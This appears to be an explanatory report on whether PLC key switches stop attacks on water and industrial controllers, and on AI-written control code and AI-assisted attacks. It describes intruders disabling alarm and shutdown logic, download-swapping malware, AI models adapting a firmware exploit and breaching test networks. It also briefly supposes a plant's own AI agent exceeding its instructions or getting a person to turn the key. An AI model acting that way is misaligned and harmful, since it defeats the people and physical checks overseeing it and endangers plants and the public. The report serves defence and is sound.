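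Often the owner did not choose the switch setting. Many small utilities depend on an integrator, a contractor that installs and maintains control systems for many customers. An integrator that supports 40 towns over modems would have to ask someone in each town to turn a key before every program change. The FBI and its partner agencies warned in July 2026 that some service providers rely on internet connections for this work and may not know about the attacks. CISA (2026) added that operators, vendors or integrators may have installed modems that don't appear in any records. An owner who doesn't know that a controller is on the internet has little reason to worry about the position of its key switch.

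Staff may not know what the key does, either. Dragos writes that before Triton, few people outside automation and control-system support knew or thought about the position of these switches.

Leaving the key at REMOTE is convenient, but it keeps the program open to change for much longer. Suppose a controller needs ten one-hour program changes a year. If somebody returns the key to RUN after each one, the program is open to change for 10 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.1% of the time. If the key stays at REMOTE, the program is open all year. Someone who scans the internet and tries every controller that responds would almost never reach this one during those ten hours. An intruder who is already in the network can wait for them, as the Triton intruders could have done, so returning the key promptly helps most against opportunists.

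### Nobody has published a count

The evidence that keys are often left open is testimony. Mustard and Ayala say this happens "routinely" but give no figure. *On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems* (2017), a study of malicious control programs, also says that plants often keep controllers in the setting that allows remote changes. But the attacks it describes need that setting, so the remark also serves to justify the paper's assumption that controllers are left in it.

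A forum post may be the most believable of the three accounts, because its writer was not making a point about security. In *PLC 5/15 powers up in remote program mode*, Don asked why an old Rockwell controller kept starting up in programming mode, and mentioned in passing that "all our processors are set in remote mode". That is only one site, though, and none of this testimony shows whether the share of switches left open across industry is nearer 20% or 80%.

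Dragos sells monitoring software that detects changes of key position, so it and similar companies may already have much of the data on switch positions. None of them seems to have published it.

Counts of controllers on the internet are easier to find, but they don't show how many would have accepted a new program, because a controller with its key at RUN still responds. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* found 5,219 Rockwell devices responding on the public internet in April 2026, 3,891 of them in the United States. A disproportionate share of the American devices were on cellular networks, which suggests they were at field sites. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, reports that Censys' worldwide figure was 4,148 by early August and explains why such counts differ.

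### The Unitronics attacks of 2023

The 2026 campaign had a precedent in November 2023, when a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers began attacking Israeli-made Unitronics controllers, which have a built-in operator's screen. The FBI ties the group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The intruders left a message on the screens declaring all Israeli-made equipment a legal target.

The attackers needed little skill to get in. *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), a US government advisory, says the controllers were on the public internet with default passwords. The best-known victim was the water authority of Aliquippa, near Pittsburgh, where the attackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line on 25 November. Secureworks' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* describes the campaign as global and probably opportunistic.

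The attackers compromised at least 75 devices. Press coverage focused on the defaced screens, but they also replaced the controllers' valid programs with their own, and the FBI wrote in July 2026 that this malicious code was still turning up. The FBI's account doesn't mention a mode switch on the Unitronics controllers, so these attacks are poor evidence of what a switch set to RUN would have stopped. They show that the group was loading programs onto controllers more than two years before the 2026 campaign became public.

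### Reprogramming with the makers' own software

On 7 April 2026, the FBI and five other US agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated intruders were disrupting controllers in local government, water and energy. The agencies had identified disruptions since at least March. The intruders had controlled some of the internet addresses listed in the warning since January 2025.

The first version of the advisory named two Rockwell product lines, the CompactLogix and the smaller Micro850. The update of 22 July added Schneider Electric's Modicon M340 and Siemens' S7-1200, and reported much more serious effects. In April the FBI had reported only that the intruders copied project files and altered the data on operators' screens. By July it had also found that they had changed and deleted logic.

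The intruders connected from rented computers abroad, using the same software that engineers use: Rockwell's Studio 5000 Logix Designer, Schneider's EcoStruxure Control Expert and Siemens' TIA Portal. Censys found that seven of the eight addresses in the April advisory belonged to a single Windows engineering workstation. The agencies describe the victims' controllers as misconfigured and report no new flaw in the products. They also don't mention AI. The intruders had little need for AI to build an attack tool, because the makers' software could already serve as one.

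At one US victim, the intruders loaded a project file that kept the logic that the rest of the process needed but added instructions that overrode the safe operating limits. On the tank, such a program would still start the pump at two metres and stop it at four, so operators would see nothing unusual. But if the stop command failed, the altered program would not respond to the rising level.

The agencies also found changes inside Add-On Instructions, which are blocks of logic that engineers write once and use in many places. If one controller runs six tanks and all six use the same block for their high-level alarm, one change to the block can disable all six alarms. An engineer who reads only the main program may miss the change, because the line that calls the block looks the same as before.

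Such changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, which let systems become unsafe without warning operators. IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026) treats this as part of the attack on the one victim whose project file was altered. The agencies describe the disabled logic and the altered file separately, and they don't say how many victims had shutdown or alarm logic disabled.

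They attribute the 2026 attacks to an Iranian-affiliated group and name CyberAv3ngers only in connection with earlier activity. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November after joint research with Siemens, however, attributes a sustained campaign against water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain to CyberAv3ngers. It describes a shift from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls.

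### The lockouts of late July

A second wave began four days after the July update. Vicens (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*, that a "coordinated cyberattack" hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. In the city of Braham, the attackers disabled the computerised controls and briefly shut down the well and the treatment plant, according to Cheek. Plymouth lost cellular contact with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations.

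Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents by 30 July, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice issued with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The attackers targeted two older Rockwell models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. They changed the controllers' network addresses, which cut the controllers off from the office, and set passwords that locked the owners out. Intruders had used a password in the same way at the Polish heat plant seven months earlier.

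Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It later said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

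The FBI suggested that the attackers may have benefited from victims sharing contractors. Third parties had supplied several victims with similar network setups, so a method that worked on one customer could work on the next. At least one organisation also found differences in its control programs across several sites.

The FBI notice does not identify the attackers. *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems*, a joint report by the National Rural Water Association and CISA from the time of the attacks, said that they coincided with the Iranian-affiliated campaign but that investigators had not yet attributed them. The security company Forescout found no confirmation that the attackers had used any known software flaw.

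### What a key at RUN would have blocked

The table lists each reported action. The victims' switch positions are unknown in every row because neither the joint advisory nor the FBI notice gives them.

| Reported action | Device | Would RUN have blocked it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the program from the controller | several makes | no on Rockwell's larger controllers |
| Loading an altered program (one victim) | make not stated | yes if it was a CompactLogix |
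| Changing or deleting logic, including shutdowns and alarms | includes Rockwell controllers | yes on a CompactLogix |
| Altering data on operators' screens | method not stated | no if the intruders changed it on the screen's own computer |
| Installing remote-access software (one report) | cellular modem | no |
| Changing network addresses and passwords | MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 | yes according to the FBI, but no published test confirms it |
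| Changing control programs (at least one report) | probably MicroLogix | yes on a MicroLogix 1100 |
| Replacing programs in 2023 | Unitronics | unknown |

Tests support some of these answers. *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2022) examined what various controllers accept while running. A MicroLogix 1100 and a ControlLogix, a larger relative of the CompactLogix, both refused program downloads at RUN, but the ControlLogix still let the researchers copy its program and write to some of its data.

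An intruder can learn from a copied program how the plant works, including which value holds the tank's alarm limit. On a Rockwell controller, RUN would have blocked the program changes that the agencies describe, but the intruder could still use that knowledge to silence the alarm by raising its limit with a data write, if the engineers had left the value writable.

The answers also depend on the controller's make. Rockwell Automation advises owners to set the Micro850's mode switch to "Run", as it does for its larger controllers. The S7-1200 has no mode switch. The agencies don't describe a switch on the Modicon M340, and RUN may not work there as it does on a Rockwell controller.

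The program changes give some indication of where the victims' keys were set. Add-On Instructions are a feature of Rockwell's Logix controllers, which include the CompactLogix. If a CompactLogix at RUN blocks every program change and the intruders changed the program anyway, then the key was not at RUN at the time, unless they used a flaw that nobody has reported. The key was more likely at REMOTE than at PROGRAM, because PROGRAM would have halted the process and somebody would have noticed. A few keys may have been at REMOTE only for an hour of maintenance, but that is unlikely to explain a campaign of this size.

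IOActive concludes from the July update that the April advice had not contained the campaign. The attacks continued, but nobody has reported whether the later victims had followed the advice, so the continued attacks are not evidence that the RUN setting failed.

### Check the program before locking it in

In April, the agencies advised owners to set the physical switch to RUN, use PROGRAM or REMOTE only while updating or downloading software, and switch back immediately afterwards. They listed this among the immediate steps, after disconnecting the controller from the internet. The EPA's short version for water systems, which the Virginia Department of Health's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) reproduces, has three steps, and setting the switch to RUN is the second. CISA's alert of 30 July recommended disconnection, passwords and a list of approved network addresses but left out the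 switch, which the FBI notice of the same day included.

In July the agencies added a warning that owners should review and validate the project file before turning the key to RUN, because RUN locks in whatever program is on the controller.

Suppose intruders removed the high-level alarm from the tank's program on 20 March. On 8 April the owner reads the first version of the advisory, drives out and turns the key to RUN. The controller now blocks further program changes, but it keeps running the intruders' program. If the plant has an alarm on the key position, that alarm clears. The owner believes the controller is safe, but the tank still has no high-level alarm. Even after someone discovers the change, an engineer cannot send the correct program from the office until someone goes back and turns the key.

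The agencies advise checking a program by comparing it with a known good copy, both by eye and with the maker's tools. The comparison should include the reusable blocks and the settings for inputs and outputs. A backup needs the same check before anyone restores it. In this example, restoring a backup from 1 April would bring back the intruders' changes. The agencies recommend storing backups offline so that owners can recover quickly. They also advise checking modems, operators' screens and workstations, because an intruder who still controls the modem could return as soon as the key leaves RUN.

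Some small utilities may find this hard because the only good copy of the program may be on a contractor's laptop. Or they may have no good copy, and then somebody has to read the logic line by line and decide what each part is for.

The best order of steps depends on how soon the owner can disconnect the controller from the internet. If that can be done at once, there is time to check the program, correct it and then turn the key. If the connection has to stay up for a few days, leaving the key at REMOTE during the check gives the intruders more time to make changes. On a Rockwell Logix controller that is already running the plant, it may then be safer to turn the key to RUN first, since an engineer can still read the program in that position, and to go back to REMOTE only if the program needs correcting. But turning the key to RUN on a halted controller would start a program that nobody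 has checked.

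## What does the switch protect against when an engineer turns it for AI-written code?

An engineer who decides to load a program drafted by an AI assistant turns the key to allow the download. The key then gives no protection against a bad program, because the controller accepts a download without checking what the new logic will do. In one 2026 test, about one in eight programs from the best model compiled normally and then failed. If the key stays at RUN between changes, somebody still has to go to the cabinet before new code can be loaded.

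### From a written request to a running program

Siemens, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric all offer assistants that turn plain-language requests into controller code. The assistants differ in how much they do before a person looks at the result.

Siemens' agent works with TIA Portal, the company's programming software, and reads the plant's project. It breaks a task into steps, checks its output against the project's standards and corrects it before returning it, according to Siemens' *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026). The product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, adds that it writes and adapts code, generates test logic, fixes compile errors and changes the properties of many objects at once. The page does not specify who starts the download to the controller. A blog post on an earlier version, Antomatix's *Siemens engineering Copilot*, describes engineers pasting the code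 into TIA Portal, compiling it and downloading it after their own review. It adds that Siemens reminds users to check that the code is safe before using it on a real machine.

Rockwell Automation's AI assistant writes code for ControlLogix and CompactLogix controllers, according to the company's entry in a trade-fair listing. Both have a key switch. If it is set to RUN, someone has to walk to the cabinet and turn it before the code can be loaded, however the code gets from the assistant to the controller.

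Schneider puts the most emphasis on human oversight. Schneider Electric's *Engineering at Scale* (2025) lists "oversight over automation" among the company's principles and calls human supervision essential. The company's assistant generates, explains and tests code built from Schneider's own libraries. Payne (2026) reports in *Schneider Electric, Microsoft industrial automation AI* that newer agents, developed with Microsoft, also test the logic in simulation before it goes to the hardware.

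Siemens' S7-1200 and S7-1500 have no such key, so an engineer with full access can load the agent's code without leaving the desk, using the same software the agent wrote it in.

The makers also differ in how they describe the engineer. In the Siemens slides *Engineering Copilot TIA*, Isoketo (2026) promises customers "No need to be proficient in SCL", Siemens' text language for controllers. A Schneider speaker told ProFood World that the job still needs "an engineer who understands the machine, the process, and the safety implications". The same person could fit both descriptions, since someone can know a machine well without being able to read SCL. But that person would have to judge the code by testing it, and some of the mistakes AI models make are hard to find that way.

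### How often is the code wrong?

Three studies from August to October 2026 ran AI-written programs instead of only compiling them. All three used Structured Text, the standard text language for controllers. Siemens' version is called SCL.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 301 mostly short tasks, with a median reference program of 29 lines. Each AI-written program ran on the same inputs as a hidden reference program, and every output was compared after every scan. On the first attempt, 85% of the programs compiled, but only 75% matched the reference throughout. GPT-5.5 did best, with 97% and 84%. Its programs that compiled but didn't match, about 12 in every 100, matter most for the key, because a program that doesn't compile never reaches the controller.

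Most real changes have to fit into an existing project. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes 65 tasks in which the new code has to work inside a larger plant program, alongside 117 tasks on single blocks. The paper's system, which gives a model tools to compile, run and repair its own code, scored higher on average than the three rival systems tested, but across seven models it averaged 52 out of 100 for matching the reference outputs in the project tasks.

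*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected the programs to a simulated plant with grippers, lifts and conveyors. A program succeeded if the plant reached the required state in time, and the testers separately recorded any breach of a safety rule. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5, the only model all three studies highlight.

| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
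| Chen and colleagues | 301 | every output matches on every scan | 84% |
| Tu and colleagues, single blocks | 117 | a checker confirms at least 80% of the required properties | 82% |
| Tu and colleagues, plant projects | 65 | average match with the reference outputs | 65 out of 100 |
| Kim and colleagues, easy | 30 | simulated plant finishes the job in time | 84% |
| Kim and colleagues, medium | 40 | same | 84% |
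| Kim and colleagues, hard | 30 | same | 25% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the model could repair its work in the tests by Tu and colleagues but had only one attempt in the other rows.

The hard tasks involve separate jobs that share equipment, such as two requests for the same shuttle. GPT-5.5 broke a safety rule in 65% of its runs on the hard motion-control tasks and 32% on the hard material-handling ones. The reference programs completed all of these tasks without a violation, so the tasks were possible. Across the eight models that Chen and colleagues tested, the pass rate also fell as the reference program got longer, from 87% on tasks with a program of up to 20 lines to 49% on those with more than 80.

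These figures will date quickly. In the simulated plant, the 2024 model GPT-4o succeeded in 2% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 63%. None of the studies included the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which would probably do better. The studies also compare the models' code with finished reference programs, not with an engineer's first draft, so they don't show that AI makes more mistakes than people do. People also make mistakes in this work. When engineers audited the 117 single-block tasks, which came from an earlier benchmark, they revised 53, some of them because of wrong constants or contradictory requirements.

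### A pump that starts when its sensor fails

Chen and colleagues sorted 157 programs that ran but gave wrong outputs. The largest group, 27%, updated an output incorrectly. Another 22% had errors in arithmetic or at a boundary, such as confusing "above" with "at or above", and 16% did things at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The rest included faulty resets, wrong priorities and bad starting values.

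A mistake in priority could look like this on the tank. The engineer asks for a rule that stops the pump if the level transmitter fails, and the assistant adds a line above an existing one:

if the transmitter has failed, stop the pump

if the level is 2 metres or less, start the pump

Both lines are sensible, but a transmitter that has lost power sends no current, which the controller may read as an empty tank. Both conditions then hold, and because the controller runs the lines in order, the second overrides the first and starts the pump. The ordinary controller never detects the rising level, so it keeps pumping until the safety controller trips at 4.5 metres. Swapping the two lines fixes the fault.

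Tu and colleagues found the same mistake in code for a coking refinery. The requirement set one output value for low flow and another for a failed transmitter, with the failure value taking priority. In a rival system's code, the low-flow line overwrote the failure value. The draft from Tu and colleagues' own system instead sent the failure value in both cases. That draft also compiled, and the fault was found only when the system simulated low flow and got 2500 instead of the required 500.

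Other mistakes depend on how the machine behaves as well as on the code. Kim and colleagues describe a program that closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, but still within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece. An engineer reading the code could miss this mistake because the commands are right and in the right order.

### What a check before loading would find

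An engineer who loads the new pump program and watches the tank for an hour will see the pump start at two metres and stop at four. The mistake stays hidden until a transmitter fails, perhaps two years later.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this sort of checking misses. Comparing only the outputs at the end of each test run would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs, and comparing every fifth scan would have missed 34. In most of these programs, no wrong output lasted more than five scans. One program, for example, switched on a light one scan after the motion sensor triggered. A delay like that could matter a great deal on a fast machine, but nobody would notice it on a tank whose level rises 5 cm a minute, so the 84% pass rate reflects a strict standard for slow processes.

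The assistants can also write tests. Siemens advertises this for its agent, and Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Automation Expert AI Assistant, User Guide* (2025) lists generating test code among its functions. Tests help, but only modestly. Chen and colleagues had each model write five versions of a program, repair any compile errors and choose the best version with its own tests. This raised the average pass rate from 75% to 83%, and GPT-5.5's from 84% to 87%. In a smaller trial, they ran the models' tests on reference programs known to be correct. The correct program passed every check in only 75 of the 138 sets of tests that gave repeatable results.

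AI-written code and tests may agree with each other because both contain the same mistake about the machine. In one task that Kim and colleagues examined, a gripper had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor confirmed when the receiver had it. The AI-written program waited for the sensor before opening the gripper. A formal checker tested the program against AI-written properties that contained the same mistake, and the program passed. In the simulated plant, the gripper never opened, because the sensor could not come on until the gripper released the workpiece.

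That program failed harmlessly, but another program whose code and tests agree in the same way could fail dangerously. Formal checking also has gaps. In a separate batch of programs from Tu and colleagues' system, the checker could neither prove nor disprove any of the 174 properties of programs that contained a timer. Many trips and alarms use timers, for example to ignore a level reading that jumps for half a second.

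A useful review therefore needs knowledge that the assistant didn't supply, such as a technician's knowledge that a dead transmitter reads as an empty tank. A second engineer who knew this might catch the pump mistake quickly, and so might a second AI model if somebody told it how the transmitter fails.

### Stuxnet and the altered download

Even a perfect review can't protect the controller if the workstation sends a different program from the one the engineer approved. Stuxnet, the computer worm discovered in 2010 and best known for attacking uranium centrifuges in Iran, caused such a mismatch. According to *S3A* (2012), a paper on detecting such attacks, the worm monitored the program blocks passing between the computer and the controller, replaced legitimate blocks with infected ones, and hid the infection from the system's designers. The infected code then drove motors outside their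 safe range.

Suppose the workstation for the tank has a similar infection. The engineer approves a program with the high-level trip at 4.5 metres, turns the key and starts the download. The workstation instead sends a program with the trip at 6 metres. When the engineer reads the program back to check it, the same workstation displays 4.5 metres. The engineer then turns the key to RUN, which blocks corrections to the altered program.

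The key could not have prevented this swap, wherever it was set for the rest of the year, because the engineer turned it to allow an intended download. On a controller that blocks downloads in RUN, the key limits such swaps to the times when it is in another position. Reading the program back with a second, clean computer would expose the change, provided that the controller accurately reports the program it holds.

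An AI assistant also comes between what the engineer intends and what the controller runs, but anyone can read its changes in the project. However, the Siemens agent can alter properties across a whole project in one request. An engineer who accepts 300 small changes has probably not read them all, so a harmful one could go unnoticed without being hidden.

### Twenty hours a year or four hundred

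If AI makes changes cheaper to write, plants may make more of them, and each one opens the key. The share of the year for which a controller accepts new programs is

share open = changes a year × hours open per change ÷ 8,760

If a plant makes ten changes a year and leaves the key switch set to allow changes for two hours each time, to load, test and correct the program, the switch is in that position for 20 hours, or 0.23% of the year. With 200 changes, that rises to 400 hours, or 4.6%. These figures are illustrative, since the number of changes a plant makes will vary enormously.

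But AI could also make each session shorter, or let engineers save up changes and load them together. The last two rows of the table show the possible effect.

| Changes a year | How the plant loads them | Openings | Hours open | Share of the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | singly, 2 hours each | 10 | 20 | 0.23% |
| 200 | singly, 2 hours each | 200 | 400 | 4.6% |
| 200 | singly, 15 minutes each | 200 | 50 | 0.57% |
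| 200 | monthly batches, 4 hours each | 12 | 48 | 0.55% |

The reply is right about the hours, since either method removes more than nine-tenths of the extra exposure. But faster drafting alone won't shorten the sessions, because engineers can draft with the key at RUN. Tu and colleagues report that projects at their company took 45% less development time with AI help, but much of that saving may come from work done with the key at RUN. To shorten a session, AI has to reduce the time engineers spend trying out and correcting the program on the real controller. Testing the program in simulation first could reduce that time.

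Short sessions also do little against an intruder or malicious code already waiting for the key to turn, because one session is enough. In three months, roughly the time the Triton intruders had, a plant in the second or third row would have about 50 sessions. A plant that loads monthly would have three, about as many as the plant with ten changes.

Batching changes makes faults harder to trace. If the tank malfunctions the morning after a monthly batch of 17 changes, the engineer has to investigate all 17 instead of one. If one AI-written change in eight compiles but behaves incorrectly, as in GPT-5.5's results, that batch would contain about two faulty changes before review. Real edits may be easier or harder than the test tasks, so the true number could be quite different.

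The table's figures also depend on somebody turning the key back after every edit, which is probably the weakest assumption. At 40 minutes of walking per edit, 200 edits a year would take 133 hours. A team would probably leave the key at REMOTE instead, which would keep the controller open for 100% of the year.

### What turning the key still achieves

The clearest benefit is that nobody can load a program unattended. Tu and colleagues' system loads a test copy of its code, forces the inputs, reads the outputs and tries again, averaging 34 requests to the model per project task. This is a sensible way to find mistakes on a test controller, but on the controller that runs the tank, a series of half-finished programs would drive a real pump. With that controller's key at RUN, the agent must test its code elsewhere.

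A key also limits a mistake to one controller. Suppose six tanks each have a Rockwell controller and the assistant revises a block of logic that all six use. The engineer turns the key on the first controller and loads the new version. If somebody sends it to all six by mistake, the other five reject it because their keys haven't been turned, so a fault in the new version would affect only one pump program.

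Going to the cabinet to turn the switch puts a person on site when the new program first runs, which helps if the pump behaves unexpectedly in the first few minutes. It helps less if the cabinet is in a locked room two floors from the tank. One engineer quoted by Tu and colleagues used AI to help finish the code for an urgent order in a single day before a holiday, but still planned to go to the customer's site to commission it. Tu and colleagues leave final acceptance to plant tests and engineer-led commissioning.

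Turning the key also ties the change to a time and place. The key doesn't record who turned it, but a plant that logs its position can list every period in which a new program could have arrived through a normal download. If the program on the controller differs from the approved copy and nobody turned the key to allow downloads that month, something is seriously wrong. The log works well for this when the key is turned ten times a year, but an investigator learns much less from it at 200, because almost any change will fall close to a legitimate session.

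The benefit of the pause before loading is harder to judge. Walking to the cabinet gives the engineer a few minutes to reconsider the change, but not to review the code, which is back at the workstation. An engineer who turns the key once a month may well stop to ask whether the change is ready, but one who turns it every working day will probably do it out of habit, much as Petro Rabigh's operators reportedly acknowledged the daily program-mode alarm.

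## Does the switch hold when an AI is attacking or acting outside its instructions?

The mode switch matters most against changes that nobody at the plant wants, whether they come from an attacker's AI or from the plant's own agent exceeding its instructions. On makes where RUN blocks program downloads, a working switch set to RUN should block them from either source. But AI makes it easier to find flaws that bypass a firmware-enforced switch, and it can also make the data writes that RUN allows or ask a person to turn the key. US agencies reported in August 2026 that intruders were using AI-written scripts against real controllers. Nobody seems to have published a case in which AI got a program past a switch that was set to block it.

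### What AI makes cheaper

An attacker who wants to load a program onto a controller set to RUN has to find a flaw in the firmware, wait for an engineer to turn the key, or persuade someone to turn it. Waiting took little effort even before AI, since a few lines of ordinary code can detect when the key moves.

AI's ability to find flaws has changed much more. Irregular's September 2026 evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, compared that OpenAI model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top group, called Elite. Attackers have also begun to use AI for this. According to Forescout, Google described in May 2026 what it believed was the first real attack with an AI-generated exploit (code that takes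 advantage of a flaw) for a previously unknown flaw.

AI also lets an attacker study many plants' controllers at once, with as many copies of a model as the budget allows, while a human specialist can study only one plant's at a time. Running more copies doesn't make the keys any faster to turn, because each controller has its own key and a person has to stand in front of the controller to turn it.

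### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

The NSA (2026) and four other US agencies published their warning about AI-generated attack scripts on 19 August. The targets are five families of Siemens controller, from the S7-200 to the S7-1500, including the safety versions of the S7-1500. The sectors most affected include manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial facilities.

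The intruders use internet scanning services to find exposed, poorly protected controllers, and get in where the owner left the default password or barely configured one. Their scripts rely on a free software library that already handles the controllers' protocol, so much of the hard work was done before AI wrote the rest. The Triton intruders probably had to work out their protocol themselves.

The agencies write that AI saves attackers time and also lets them try new routes quickly and adapt to defences. The NSA advisory doesn't explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts, or how long the same work would have taken without AI. Nothing described in the advisory needed an advanced model, since the intruders relied on exposed controllers, weak passwords and published flaws.

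So far the activity looks mostly like preparation. The intruders read data blocks, apparently to learn how each plant works, and wrote to some. The agencies suggest the writes could have been reconnaissance, a test of the tools, or groundwork for a later attack. They list safety incidents and damaged equipment as possible results but report no cases of either.

Their recommended protections include:

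- installing security updates and taking controllers off the internet
- setting passwords and the controllers' built-in protection levels
- letting only approved workstations use the programming software
- watching for writes outside planned maintenance, and for changes that have no work order

A physical mode switch is not among them, although the FBI and its partner agencies had listed it among the immediate steps against the Iranian-affiliated intruders four months earlier. This may be because switches give less protection on these controllers. Some have no switch that locks the program, and an S7-300 with its key switch at RUN still accepts program changes from anyone with the password.

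The omission probably made little difference against this particular activity, because an S7-300 accepts data writes even in RUN. But the protection levels that replace the switch are software locks, which anyone with a stolen password can open from anywhere.

### Adapting an exploit with Claude

The security company Forescout tested how well AI can attack a controller's firmware directly. Its researchers already had a working exploit for one WAGO controller model, and they used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to adapt it to a similar controller. Claude had the original exploit, a copy of the second controller's firmware, analysis tools and the controller itself. The exploit uses a flaw with a 2021 identifier that lets an attacker run code without logging in.

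Claude succeeded in running code on the controller, but only with a lot of help. The first version the researchers used, Claude Sonnet 4.6, pointed to a different possible flaw, which they set aside. One session produced an exploit that didn't work. Claude then crashed the controller, but could not run code on it until the researchers changed to Claude Opus 4.6, showed it the relevant part of the firmware and helped it interpret that code.

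| Stage | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Crash the second controller | worked, after a failed session |
| Run code on it | worked after 8 hours 32 minutes, spread over several days, for $535.74 in AI use |
| Write two harmless demonstration programs | worked, in 12 minutes |
| Install a hidden implant | failed, and permanently disabled the controller |

Daniel dos Santos, who leads the research team, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI needed the researcher's help to work out what to exploit and how. Forescout also concedes that, without AI, the same researcher might have finished faster and more cheaply, and still had a working controller at the end.

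But the company used generally available models, and it says others, such as Anthropic's Mythos, are the ones now finding flaws at scale. The 12 minutes may be the most worrying figure, because nearly all the effort went into getting the first code to run, and writing more after that was easy.

### What this means for a firmware-enforced switch

Forescout's report doesn't mention a mode switch, so the experiment didn't directly test one. But the exploit didn't use a program download, and it ran before any login. As with PLC2Shell, a firmware check of the key's position would probably not have stopped it, but an AND gate on the network line would have.

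How much AI weakens a firmware-enforced switch therefore depends on where the flaw is. Only a program already on the controller could exploit the flaw Triton used, so an AI that finds a similar flaw still has to get past the key. If the flaw is in the code that receives network messages, as on the WAGO controller, the key may make no difference.

Adapting exploits matters because controllers vary so much. An attacker has to rework an exploit like Triton's for each version it doesn't fit, and that variety has given owners some accidental protection. Forescout's experiment attacked exactly this obstacle, and once an exploit works on one version, it should work on every controller with the same hardware and firmware:

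cost per controller = cost of one adaptation × number of versions ÷ number of controllers

If an attacker finds 1,000 exposed controllers with ten different versions among them, ten adaptations would cost about $5,400 at Forescout's price, or a little over $5 per controller. This excludes the researcher's time, which was probably the larger expense and is the most likely to shrink as models need less help.

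A failed attempt can also do harm. If an attacker's AI permanently disabled the controller that runs the tank's pump, the plant would have to find a replacement and load the program onto it before the tank could run automatically again. That might satisfy an attacker who only wanted disruption, but it would not suit one who wanted to stay hidden. Forescout advises owners to treat repeated crashes as a possible sign of an attack.

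Nobody seems to have reported an attack on a working plant in which AI found a flaw that bypassed a mode switch.

### How quickly an AI can reach the controller

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. Its best-known result of 2026 comes from Zero Energy, its hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the range in every completed run, by routes the institute had not planted. Zero Energy is the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. It is not a power plant, so the result is less relevant to controllers than the range's name suggests.

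AISI has an industrial range called Cooling Tower. The paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, one for a 32-step attack on a corporate network and one for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A newer version completed the range in May.

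Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models in the consultancy Booz Allen's isolated laboratory met every objective in eight scenarios, changed their approach when something blocked them, and moved physical machinery.

| Test | What the AI attacked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones (AISI) | small corporate network | newer Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 attempts |
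| Cooling Tower (AISI) | industrial control system | newer Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | hardened office network | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |
| Booz Allen's laboratory | industrial network with physical equipment | every objective in eight scenarios |

All of these conditions favoured the attacker to some degree. AISI notes that The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are small and undefended, and that the model starts with access to the network. In Zero Energy, the models' safeguards were off and no security team was watching. A setup error also gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

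Even so, the results matter for the key switch because they concern the defences in front of it. In Booz Allen's laboratory, AI went from a compromised outer defence to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, according to *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026). A laboratory is smaller than a working plant, but if office networks and firewalls fail this quickly, staff have much less time to notice an intruder before the key switch is the main defence left.

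AISI's researchers also found that models got further when they had more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same amount of progress. An attacker can therefore get further through a network by paying for more of it. More computing power may also help an attacker find a flaw in the firmware that reads a key switch, but it can't close a circuit that a hardwired switch has opened.

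None of this shows how an AI agent would fare against a controller at RUN. Moving machinery in a laboratory might require a new program, which the key could block, or only a data write, which it usually would not block. A useful test would run the same attack on a real controller at REMOTE and at RUN and record which changes got through, but nobody seems to have published one.

### When the plant's own agent gets a refusal

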